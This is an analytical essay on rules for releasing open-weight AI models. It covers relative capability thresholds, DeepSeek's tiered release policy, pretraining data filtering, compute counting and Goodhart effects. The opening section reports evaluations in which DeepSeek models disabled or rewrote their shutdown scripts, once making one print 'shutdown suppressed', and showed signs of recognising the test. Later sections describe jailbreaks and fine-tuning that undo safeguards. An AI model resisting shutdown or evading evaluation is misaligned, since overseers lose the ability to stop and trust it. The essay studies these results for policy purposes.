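Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the most detailed recent outside assessment of an open Chinese model, tested the effect of filters but didn't alter the weights. It covers the version of V4 Pro that DeepSeek released on 13 August. DeepSeek paid for the work at a price agreed in advance and had no say over the tests or conclusions. The report appeared in late November, too late to inform the decision to release the model.

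Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) counts 36 evaluations, of which 16 test what the model can do, 13 test how it behaves and 7 test how well it resists attack. The model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas tested. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

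The most widely reported result came from a shutdown test. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Concordia AI put V4 Pro in a work environment with a script that would switch it off once it finished its task. The model disabled the script in 40% of relevant runs without added guardrails (protections outside the model) and in 12% with them. In one run, it changed the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and kept working.

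People who download the weights get the model with the 40% rate unless they add their own guardrails. Testing only the guarded service would have understated that rate by a factor of more than three. Most people who run an AI agent want to be able to switch it off, so they have good reason to add guardrails. The results on misuse are more worrying for open release, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack has every reason to leave guardrails out. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, lowered the model's safety scores by about 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points.

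The 28-point difference in shutdown resistance is uncertain because Concordia AI's public summary doesn't give the number of runs. With 25 runs in each condition, the 95% interval would run from about 5 to 51 points. With 250 in each, it would run from about 21 to 35. According to Faisal, the model also showed signs of recognising the test in 80% of the unguarded runs, so neither condition's rate is a good estimate of how often it would resist shutdown in ordinary use.

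The wording of the instructions can also change the results. The safety group Fangcun AI tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, through DeepSeek's public API. After a warning of imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but in only 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

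None of these figures is a worst case. Fine-tuning could make resistance to shutdown more or less common, and neither organisation tried it.

### Leaving room for improvement after release

Even a thorough test covers only the methods known at the time. In comments to NTIA, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) argued that once many people can experiment with a model, they may find prompts, software or training methods that take it past a threshold it was below at release. The safety margin below the dangerous level must therefore allow for later discoveries as well as weak elicitation.

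Heim and Koessler's range for such improvements, equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute, gives an idea of its size. To turn this into points on a dangerous-capability test, a developer can look at how scores rise across models trained with increasing compute:

margin = s × log10(G / g).

Here s is the number of points the score rises for each tenfold increase in compute. G is the total gain outsiders might eventually achieve, as a multiple of training compute, and g is the part of that gain the developer's own test already includes.

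Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60% and that s is 15 points. If outsiders could achieve a 20-fold gain and the developer tested the plain model, g is 1 and the margin is 15 × log10(20), or about 20 points. The developer shouldn't publish a model that scores above 40%. If its own fine-tuning and tools had already produced a fivefold gain, only a fourfold gain would remain for outsiders:

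| Gain still to come | Margin | Highest acceptable score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4-fold | 9 points | 51% |
| 20-fold | 20 points | 40% |
| 100-fold | 30 points | 30% |

The last row corresponds to Pistillo and Villalobos's estimate for a user who uses 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute. The 15-point and 60% values are invented. A straight line is a reasonable approximation only in the middle of a test's range.

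A developer that tests more thoroughly needs a smaller margin. If the rule sets the margin according to how thorough the test was, developers have a reason to do the expensive work. With one margin for everyone, a developer would do better to run a weak test and report the lower score.

A general estimate of G may be badly wrong for a particular danger. OpenAI's training raised gpt-oss's biology scores substantially but barely raised its hacking scores. Heim and Koessler's range also dates from 2024 or earlier, and before release developers now make many of the improvements it covers, such as training models to reason at length. That would leave outsiders less to add, unless they discover something new.

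MIRI wrote that nobody can know the true limits of a model's capabilities. Taken literally, this means no finite safety margin would be enough. Yet MIRI also thought that the models of early 2024 probably couldn't cause catastrophes and saw value in letting researchers study them openly, so in effect it accepted a very large margin. I think the right conclusion to draw from the argument is that the less anyone understands how a model might improve, the further below the danger level it should be before release.

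### Removing knowledge before training

A developer could also try to make dangerous improvements harder. Refusals are easy to undo because the weights still contain the knowledge the model refuses to share. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would be harder to misuse if its training data never included that knowledge.

They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. For the filtered versions, they searched the training text for terms associated with dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. A less strict filter sent flagged documents from the final stage to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

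The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. They did no better than chance on WMDP, a set of questions about weapons-related knowledge, when they couldn't see the answer options. They resisted fine-tuning for up to 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens of relevant biology, more than ten times as long as with the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't give them this knowledge either, though it quickly undid the protection from one of the post-training methods.

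The filter gives little protection in absolute terms. By the 6ND formula, training on 305 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, or 0.06% of the compute used in the model's original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that an attacker with the right data could reverse the filter for less than $100.

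Getting the data may be the real obstacle. The texts and questions in WMDP cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they are only a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. However, a user can supply the knowledge in a document instead of training it into the weights. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models could use it. Adding a second defence helped against this, but none of the defences they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

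OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. Besides filtering out hazardous text, it roughly halved several biology datasets, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which was trained on the full datasets. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can still learn plenty from half a dataset. But it does mean that a developer's statement that it filtered the data can't replace testing the model.

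Two follow-ups from 2026 suggest different conclusions. In one, Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models with up to 3 billion parameters. The larger the model, the more the filter reduced its ability with viral proteins, but fine-tuning restored almost all of it. Fine-tuning even the largest model cost at most about $80 in computing. The missing sequences come from a public database, so an attacker wouldn't face the data shortage that might protect a language model. These results cast doubt on the safety of the open version of ESM3, whose developer relied on the same kind of filter.

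Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further than filtering. At regular intervals during training, they made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. A model with 113 million parameters trained this way needed three times as many fine-tuning tokens to recover as one trained with filtering alone, and a model with a billion parameters needed 20 times as many. The trend is encouraging, but the larger model still needed only 2.1 million tokens, which one A100 chip at its rated speed could process in under a minute.

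That is far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the experiments define recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted medical text, an ability that probably returns sooner than the ability to answer questions. At the end of their longest attack, their model was still worse at medical questions than the filtered one. A rule requiring resistance to a certain amount of fine-tuning would have to define recovery.

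Filtering should therefore count towards eligibility only through its effect on test results. If a filtered model still lacks the dangerous capability after testers have fine-tuned it on the missing subject and given it documents and a search tool, the developer has a good argument for publishing it. Filtered models are most likely to pass where the danger depends on specialised facts. Casper and colleagues doubt that filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security work, because the two use much the same knowledge.

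The developer also has to decide whether to filter the training data before training starts. If the final tests show that a finished model contains too much dangerous information, filtering at that point means training the model again from the beginning. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that would cost about $7 million in computing at Heim and Koessler's prices.

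## Comparing a candidate with models already available

OpenAI defended the release of gpt-oss partly by showing that even a maliciously trained version added little to what people could do with other open models. A relative threshold makes this comparison a rule for release. The developer or regulator chooses a reference model, usually the strongest one that anyone can download, and checks whether the candidate exceeds it, so they don't have to decide what score on a virology test is too high.

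The idea behind this is marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools already allow:

marginal risk = expected harm if the weights are published − expected harm if they are not.

Suppose 1,000 people would misuse the open models already available, and publishing a slightly better one would raise the number to 1,010. All 1,010 might use the new model, but its release would have added only ten. NTIA judged open weights this way, by the risk they add beyond that of hosted models and older technology. It kept open the option of restricting future classes of weights.

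A comparison also avoids some problems with fixed limits. If a test overstates every model's danger by 20 points, the difference between two models stays the same. And the threshold rises when a stronger open model appears, so nobody has to revise it as training methods improve.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 is based on comparing candidate models with those already available. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that it has been described as China's first frontier risk policy written specifically for open-weight release. Users saved copies of the 12-page document before DeepSeek took it down, and several news outlets described it in detail.

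DeepSeek's policy covers four fields: cyberattack, chemical or biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Harmful manipulation means persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or a few very powerful ones. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down the model. In each field, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The model's tendencies matter less when its weights are open, because a user can change those tendencies by fine-tuning the model.

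DeepSeek then compares the candidate with two groups of models. One contains the strongest open models anyone can download, and the other, the frontier reference set, contains the world's leading hosted models. The result places the candidate in one of three tiers:

| Tier | Position in the field | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The ordinary safety assessment |
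| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open model, but below the frontier set | A red-line analysis, risk-reducing measures, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier set | A red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

A red line is a level of danger that DeepSeek wants no release to reach, whatever other models can do. At L2, the policy favours measures that still work after release, which rules out most of the filters a hosting company relies on. 刘 reports that DeepSeek also tests every open-release candidate without those filters. A model that DeepSeek has approved as a hosted service needs separate approval before its weights can be released.

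DeepSeek assigns a tier in each field separately and ignores overall rankings, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model can therefore be L1 in three fields and L3 in the fourth, and the single L3 rating is enough to hold back the weights. This method catches a model that is strong in only one field, which a general benchmark index would miss.

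The policy is stricter than the marginal-risk argument in one respect. By that argument, a candidate that only equals the best open model adds almost no risk, but DeepSeek still puts it in L2 and reviews it.

### Placing Kimi K3

DeepSeek's tiers can be tried out on another company's model. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 about a week before its weights were due for release. The strongest open model for cyberattacks had until then been GLM-5.2, from June. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) give these results:

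| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench, score for attacking known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model gained full control of the target | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Simulated company network, average steps completed out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 beats the best open model and is far from the frontier, so it would be L2 for cyberattacks.

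Other cases would be harder to place. If each of ExploitBench's 41 tasks counted as either solved or unsolved, and the two models' results were independent, the eight-point difference between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 would have a 95% margin of error of about ±19 points. The network test ranks the two models in the same order, which makes the ranking more believable. A developer with only one small test could easily mistake an L2 model for an L1 model.

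### What DeepSeek leaves to judgement

DeepSeek relies on experts to make these judgments. ChinaTechNews notes that the policy sets no fixed numerical limits and does not promise to publish the full safety-margin analysis for L3 models. DeepSeek's staff therefore have to decide how close two scores must be to count as equal, which tests to use, and how large the margin must be, so two careful teams could assign the same model to different tiers.

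Developers also have discretion over which reference models they use and how thoroughly they test them. OpenAI erred on the side of caution by testing gpt-oss more thoroughly than the models it was compared with. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a developer who tests the open reference model more thoroughly than its own model may place the candidate in L1 when it belongs in L2.

CAISI and AISI tested the American frontier models with their safeguards switched off. A competitor testing them through the ordinary interface will meet refusals, so the frontier models will score too low. A candidate will then seem to reach their level sooner than it does, which at least errs on the side of caution.

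The ethics committee that approves L2 and L3 releases has at least seven members, who come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts but doesn't have to. DeepSeek keeps the teams that evaluate models separate from those that manage releases, which helps, but some committee members still work on the products whose release they are judging. The model card, the document that accompanies each release, has to list the risk fields DeepSeek examined, summarise the test results and give reasons for publishing. This gives outsiders enough information to question a decision, but probably not enough to reproduce it.

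### An American rule that exempted published weights

The US government also distinguished between public and private weights, for a different purpose. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule restricted advanced chips and models, and created a new control, 4E091, on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The bureau was concerned that foreign governments and criminals could use such models for weapons, cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

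Mince (2025) explains in *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* that the control applied to closed weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* confirms that the control left out weights freely available to the public.

Exempting weights that are already public makes sense, since an export licence can't keep a file from someone who can download it. It may also make sense to exempt closed models that are weaker than the best open one, because a buyer who can't get them loses little. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* describes the compute threshold as adjustable, so the government could have raised it as open models improved. But adjustments based on compute alone would have lagged behind open models' capabilities as training became more efficient, so a threshold meant to follow the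 best open model has to compare what the models can do.

A safety framework from METR (2025) requires strong protection against theft of unreleased weights only for models at least as capable as an open-weight model already on the market. This is apparently meant to spare developers the expense of guarding a model less useful than what thieves can get for free.

The American control exempted published weights. A company might therefore have needed a licence to send closed weights to one foreign data centre, but the control did not stop it from publishing them to the whole world. Harithas (2025) argued that the rule could push developers and governments towards open models as a way to avoid the restrictions. An exemption for published weights therefore can't serve as a test of whether to publish them.

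The rule had little practical effect. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The bureau did not send a final rule to the White House for review until February 2026, and its published plan was to rescind portions of the original, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026).

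### Each release raises the reference

The main objection to relative thresholds is that every release makes the next one easier to approve. Suppose a rule permits any model that is at most 5% more capable than the strongest open one. After n releases, each using the full allowance, the permitted level is

R(n) = R(0) × 1.05^n.

If each new leading model scores 5% higher than the last, the score doubles after ln 2 / ln 1.05 releases, or about 14. With a new leader every month, that would take little more than a year. Each decision to release would be defensible, but together they could lead to the release of a model that nobody would have approved at the start.

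Recent increases have been larger than 5%. Kimi K3's ExploitBench score was a third higher than GLM-5.2's, and the two models came out about a month apart. At that rate, scores would double in fewer than three releases, though they can't keep rising by a third because benchmark scores have a maximum.

Small risks add up in the same way. Suppose each release has an independent 0.2% chance of enabling a catastrophe that the earlier ones didn't. A rule that assesses each release separately against a 1% limit would allow all of them, even though the combined chance is about 1.2% after six releases and 2.8% after 14.

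A relative threshold also allows one mistake to lead to others. If a dangerous model is wrongly cleared, it becomes the reference and slightly weaker models qualify because of it, whereas a fixed limit would stay the same for the next candidate. The mistake can also be another company's. DeepSeek compares its candidates with the strongest open model from any company, so a competitor with no safety policy could move DeepSeek's L1 boundary. For example, if DeepSeek had had a model midway between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, that model would have been L2 until Moonshot published K3's weights and L1 afterwards, without any change to the model or to the world's defences.

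Alibaba and Tencent have recently said they will reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models, according to 观察者网. If they do, the open reference for cyberattacks will rise more slowly than the one for general ability.

### When an equal or weaker model still adds risk

A supporter of relative thresholds can answer that once a dangerous model is public, blocking an equally capable one does little for safety and denies users its benefits. This is a good argument if the two models are near copies, but it is weaker if the new one is much smaller or cheaper to run, because more people can then use the same ability.

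AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that an attempt on the simulated network using 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. V4-Pro is the weaker attacker, so it would be L1 if GLM-5.2 were the reference. But someone with a fixed budget could run V4-Pro almost 39 times for the price of one GLM-5.2 run. The extra attempts may not help on the network, where V4-Pro stalled earlier than GLM-5.2, but they could help with shorter tasks that V4-Pro sometimes solves.

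A better comparison would hold the user's resources constant and test whether the candidate lets someone with, for example, $100 or a single laptop do more than any existing open model does. A small model distilled from a large open one could then let laptop users do more than they could before, even though it is weaker than the large model.

### Cumulative records and red lines

The usual answer to the rising reference problem is to measure from a fixed starting point as well. According to 智东西's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), DeepSeek's policy calls for every risk estimate to include the severity of the harm, its likelihood, the uncertainty and its sources, the marginal contribution, and the cumulative contribution. In the example of 14 releases, the marginal contribution is 5% each time, while the cumulative contribution reaches 98%.

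A record alone doesn't stop a release, so a rule could also limit the total increase. If each release may add up to 5%, and all releases since a given date may together add up to 20%, three successive 5% increases would pass, for a total of about 16%. A fourth would fail because it would bring the total to about 22%. A regulator could move the starting date forward once defences had improved, but would have to justify doing so.

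It is hard to hold any one company responsible for the total increase, though. If four companies each add 5%, the fourth gets blocked for a rise that the others mostly caused. That company will rightly see this as unfair, but the alternative is to let the total keep growing as long as no single company is to blame.

OpenAI's biological threshold uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, so the baseline never rises. After a few years, almost every new model exceeds it, even when the same help is already free to download.

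The other safeguard is DeepSeek's red lines, which it bases on a framework from Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The framework sets out five red lines across the four fields. Each describes a situation by its deployment environment, the source of the threat and the abilities that make the harm possible. Whether a model crosses a red line doesn't depend on what competitors have published.

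Kimi K3 is an example of why such a fixed point is needed. In one of ten attempts, it completed the whole attack on the simulated network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI and AISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders and included a planted route to the target, so real networks would be harder to attack. A red-line analysis would require deciding whether this level of ability is acceptable in a model that anyone can download, which can't be determined from K3's rank between GLM-5.2 and the frontier.

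DeepSeek requires the red-line analysis only from L2 upwards, which leaves a gap. If a company publishes a model that crosses a red line, DeepSeek can release anything weaker as L1, even if the weaker model crosses the line too. Closing the gap needn't take much work. Someone could run the analysis on each new reference model and publish the result. If the reference model crossed a line, developers would have to analyse later candidates in that field even when they ranked below it. AISI already does part of this work by testing the leading open models for cyberattack ability.

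Red lines reintroduce the problems of dangerous-capability tests, including weak elicitation and uncertain links to harm. Comparing a candidate with other models means a developer has to deal with these problems less often, but does not eliminate them.

### Measuring the gap in months

DeepSeek's L2 is the gap between the best open model and the frontier. AISI measures that gap in time, by finding a closed model that performs about as well as the open one and taking the difference between their release dates.

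For its July 2026 estimate, AISI used 70 short cybersecurity tasks at four levels of difficulty, from those a technically trained beginner could solve to those needing more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI also ran each model ten times on the simulated company network.

| Open model | Short tasks: comparable closed model | Simulated network: comparable closed model |
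| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

AISI concludes that leading open models trail by four to seven months in cyber capability, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests. It also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

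The method is coarse because closed models are released months apart, and a small change in a score can change which one an open model is matched to. The range for GLM-5.2 is three months wide because Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were released three months apart. The method also does not count the time a laboratory has a model before releasing it to customers, so open models trail the most advanced private models by longer than estimated.

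A more serious problem is that a month doesn't always stand for the same amount of progress. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every d months, a lag of m months corresponds to a ratio of

2^(m/d)

between the tasks that closed and open models can handle. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, as estimated in February 2026. On that figure, the lag of 2025 corresponds to tasks 2.4 to 4.4 times as long, and the newer lag to tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. But two closed models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above that trend. If the doubling time has fallen to three months, a lag of four to seven months means tasks 2.5 to 5 times as long, and the gap in ability hasn't narrowed at all.

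AISI's estimate can't settle this, because the open models it tested matched closed ones from before the April jump. Adding four to seven months to April would suggest an open equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI warns against this kind of prediction, and Kimi K3 was still far from the frontier in July. The estimate also covers only cyberattacks, and a model five months behind in hacking could be further behind, or level, in biology.

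The lag is more useful to defenders. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which companies with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before the same abilities are available without safeguards. A release rule could guarantee this time, for example by allowing developers to publish a model only after hosted models of equal ability have been available for six months. Under that rule, GLM-5.2, which matched a February model on the short tasks, could not have been released until August, instead of June.

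Under that rule, the reference would still rise. The permitted level would trail the frontier by six months and double as often as the frontier does. Defenders would have the same amount of time to prepare for each advance, whether or not they needed more.

### Releases on a schedule

The Manhattan Institute's proposal would tie American laboratories' antitrust protection to regular, independently evaluated open-weight releases. The risk added by these releases would depend largely on the age of the models. Open models are four to seven months behind the leading hosted models, so a hosted model that led the field a year ago is probably weaker than what people can already download. Publishing it would add little risk of cyberattacks. A model that led three months ago would probably raise the level of capability openly available, and its developer would need much better evidence of safety.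 The measured lag is a rough starting point for a release schedule, as long as someone updates it and measures it separately in biology and other fields.

An independent evaluator would also remove the conflict of interest in DeepSeek's arrangement, where the company's own committee gives the approval. But a company that would lose valuable legal protection by missing a scheduled release has a reason to want a quick and favourable evaluation. The law would have to treat a company that withholds a release on the evaluator's advice as having kept its commitment, and companies shouldn't be able to choose evaluators who rarely give that advice for that reason.

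## How developers can respond to a threshold, and how rules are written against it

Shopping for a lenient evaluator is one way a company can satisfy a release rule without making its model safer. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, observing that statistical regularities tend to break down when someone uses them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

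### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms, only one of which requires anyone to work against the regulator.

Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary measurement error. A model's test score equals its true danger plus noise. Suppose models' true danger averages 50 on a 100-point scale, and the test's errors vary as much as the danger itself does. If both follow a normal distribution, models that score 30 have an average true danger of 40, because their low scores are partly luck. A regulator who clears every model that scores below 35 will clear them. A more accurate test reduces this effect but can't remove it.

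In extremal Goodhart, a rule relies on a relationship outside the range where anyone has observed it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. A regulator might find that, among models scoring 20% to 40% on a virology test, each extra ten points brings slightly more help to beginners. At 90%, that pattern could fail in either direction. Extra knowledge may add no help because beginners lack manual skill, or it may add much more because the models can now guide a whole project.

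Causal Goodhart happens when a regulator's intervention breaks the link between a model's test score and the knowledge the test is meant to measure. If a rule requires developers to train models to refuse dangerous requests before the official test, scores will fall to near zero, as gpt-oss's did, because the models refuse to answer. The dangerous knowledge will still be in the weights.

Adversarial Goodhart involves someone whose goals differ from the rule-maker's. A developer who wants to avoid a review could stop training at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and recover the lost ability by having the model reason for longer. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to the story, possibly a legend, that a British bounty on dead cobras in India led people to breed cobras.

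El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the damage from optimising for a measure depends on the tail of the distribution of gaps between measure and goal. When very large gaps are common enough, optimising hard for the measure can make the real outcome worse, which they call strong Goodhart. In the weak form, further optimisation is merely useless. Compute may well have the dangerous kind of tail, since most low-compute models are harmless but a few specialised or distilled ones are far more capable than their compute suggests. If Kaplan is right to worry that a limit on loss would push developers towards riskier reinforcement learning, that would be an example of the strong form.

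### The French firms with 49 employees

Economists have used French labour law to study how companies respond to sharp thresholds. At 50 employees, a firm had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and report its labour contracts every month. Large dismissals also became more expensive.

*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax data from 1995 to 2007, including about 200,000 manufacturing firms. In most countries the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases, but France had a spike at 49 employees and a shortage of firms from 50 to about 58. Economists call such a cluster bunching. Hot Air's *Why France has so many 49-employee companies* (2012) reports 2.4 times as many firms with 49 employees as with 50. About 12% of firms with 49 employees still had exactly 49 a year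 later, while 4% of firms with 47 employees and 2% of firms with 52 stayed the same size.

Garicano and colleagues estimate that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour, with a jump in cost at the 50th employee of about a fifth of one worker's annual pay. The tax estimate ranges from 0.7% to 5.9%, depending on how they assume output grows with firm size. Even this fairly small jump seems to have been enough to produce a visible cluster of firms just below 50 employees.

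However, the firms may have been larger than they reported. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) recalculated firms' sizes from payroll records, and the spike disappeared. The share of firms reporting too few employees rose from about 50% to 70% around the threshold. Firms with 51 employees were especially likely to leave out two, and firms with 52 to leave out three, so both reported 49.

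Firms faced heavy fines for false payroll records but none for a wrong headcount on a tax return. The legal headcount was also hard to calculate and not public, so unions and employees relied on the declared one. The share of firms with a works council, or trying to elect one, jumped from about 25% to 60% once the declared number passed 49.

Garicano and colleagues doubt that misreporting explains much. They find a break at 50 employees in payroll data too, though a fainter one, and annual hours per worker rise by about 3.6% just below the threshold. Firms had no reason to lie about hours. The rise isn't decisive evidence, because if researchers divide total hours by the reported number of employees, a firm that reports 49 when it has 51 will appear to get 4% more hours from each. Both studies find that firms respond to the threshold, but they differ on how much of the response was misreporting.

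Compute thresholds have the same weaknesses as the French headcount. The legal total is hard to calculate and usually isn't public, and regulators rely on what developers report. A cluster of reported totals just below 10^25 FLOP would therefore not prove that developers had trained smaller models.

### Looking for bunching among AI models

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training compute, an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, is close enough to the EU's threshold of 10^25 to raise suspicion that its developer deliberately stayed below it, but one model can't establish a pattern. To check whether models bunch just below a threshold, researchers could use a public database such as Epoch AI's and count the models in bands of equal width on a log scale on either side, for example 8 to 10 × 10^24 FLOP and 10 to 12.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

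Bunching is hard to detect with so few models. Suppose researchers found 11 models in the lower band and five in the upper one. If each of the 16 were equally likely to fall in either band, chance alone would put 11 or more in the lower band about one time in ten. Far fewer models come close to 10^26 FLOP, so bunching there would be even harder to detect.

Errors in the estimates would also blur any cluster. The European Commission accepts a developer's compute estimate if, in the developer's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30%. If a developer reports 9.7 × 10^24, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.8 × 10^24 to 1.26 × 10^25, a wider range than the two bands together. The search would be most reliable for open-weight models, because anyone can check their parameter counts and many developers publish the number of training tokens.

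Even a clear cluster could have a cause other than avoidance. Better methods let developers use less compute whether or not there is a law, and a company short of chips may only have enough for a run just below the threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about three times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, which looks like ordinary growth. But efficiency should lower compute across the whole range, while avoidance should leave a gap only at the legal threshold, and only after developers learned of the rule. Researchers could test this by looking for similar gaps at numbers with no legal meaning, such as 5 × 10^24, and in models from before the AI Act. Internal plans showing that a developer had cut a larger run to stay under the threshold would be stronger evidence than any statistics.

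Open-weight developers are the best group to study for responses to the EU's threshold, because they lose more than other developers by crossing it. The AI Act exempts developers who release models under a free and open-source licence from some documentation duties and, if they are based outside the EU, from having to appoint a representative there. When a model counts as posing systemic risk, they lose these exemptions and also take on the extra duties that apply to every developer of such a model.

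The developer's motive hardly matters when deciding whether to publish a model. If a model just below the threshold can help someone attack a hospital's network, it is equally dangerous whether its developer was evading the law or had found better training data.

### What counts, and until when

A compute limit must define which computation counts toward it. The 2023 US order did not say how to count fine-tuning. As Pistillo and Villalobos point out, a developer could have trained a model to just below the threshold, then kept training it on general-purpose data and called this fine-tuning.

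The EU responds by counting compute cumulatively. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a developer should count all the compute that contributes to the model's abilities, including fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count the compute for all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning.

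A developer can also leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because it may be impossible to tell such data from other public text. This wording seems to leave a gap. A developer that uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP for training and 2 × 10^24 for generating private data has a total of 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. By publishing the data, it might bring the count back down to 9 × 10^24 without changing the model. A better clause would exclude only the compute used for public data that somebody else generated.

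Pistillo and Villalobos think that counting every bit of fine-tuning would be impractical, since developers have published tens of thousands of modified versions of Llama alone. They would count it only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They get this figure from the scaling law in the Chinchilla research, in which a 2% fall in loss requires

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times as much compute, or 14.4% more. Random variation in the loss is about 1%, so a 2% fall is roughly the smallest improvement that researchers can be confident is real.

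This is a sensible way to separate adjustment from continued training, but it creates a second threshold that developers can stay below. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and fine-tune it with 14% more, reaching 1.03 × 10^26 without having to count the fine-tuning. The figure also concerns general ability, and improving a model at particular tasks can take far less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that did so greatly with only 0.1% to 1% of the model's pretraining compute, and someone training a model for one kind of attack might need no more than that.

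Some techniques reduce the compute count without hiding anything. In model expansion, a developer trains a small model and enlarges it instead of training a large one from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of the compute, and they recommend adjusting the count to correct for it. Without an adjustment, a model equivalent to one trained from scratch with 10^25 FLOP might have a count between 2.4 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^24. An adjustment based on such a wide range would be easy to dispute.

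The rule must also specify when to stop counting training compute. If counting stopped at release, a developer could release a model early and finish training it afterwards. The European Commission's guidelines treat everything the same developer does after the start of the main pretraining run as work on one model, including training after release. The developer has to estimate the total before that run begins and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. This works well for a hosted model, but an earlier version released with open weights stays in circulation even if later training crosses the threshold. A release rule should therefore also count any further training the developer already plans.

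### Building on another company's model

After an open-weight release, another company can continue training the model. The EU makes that company responsible for the modified model if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, a third of the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

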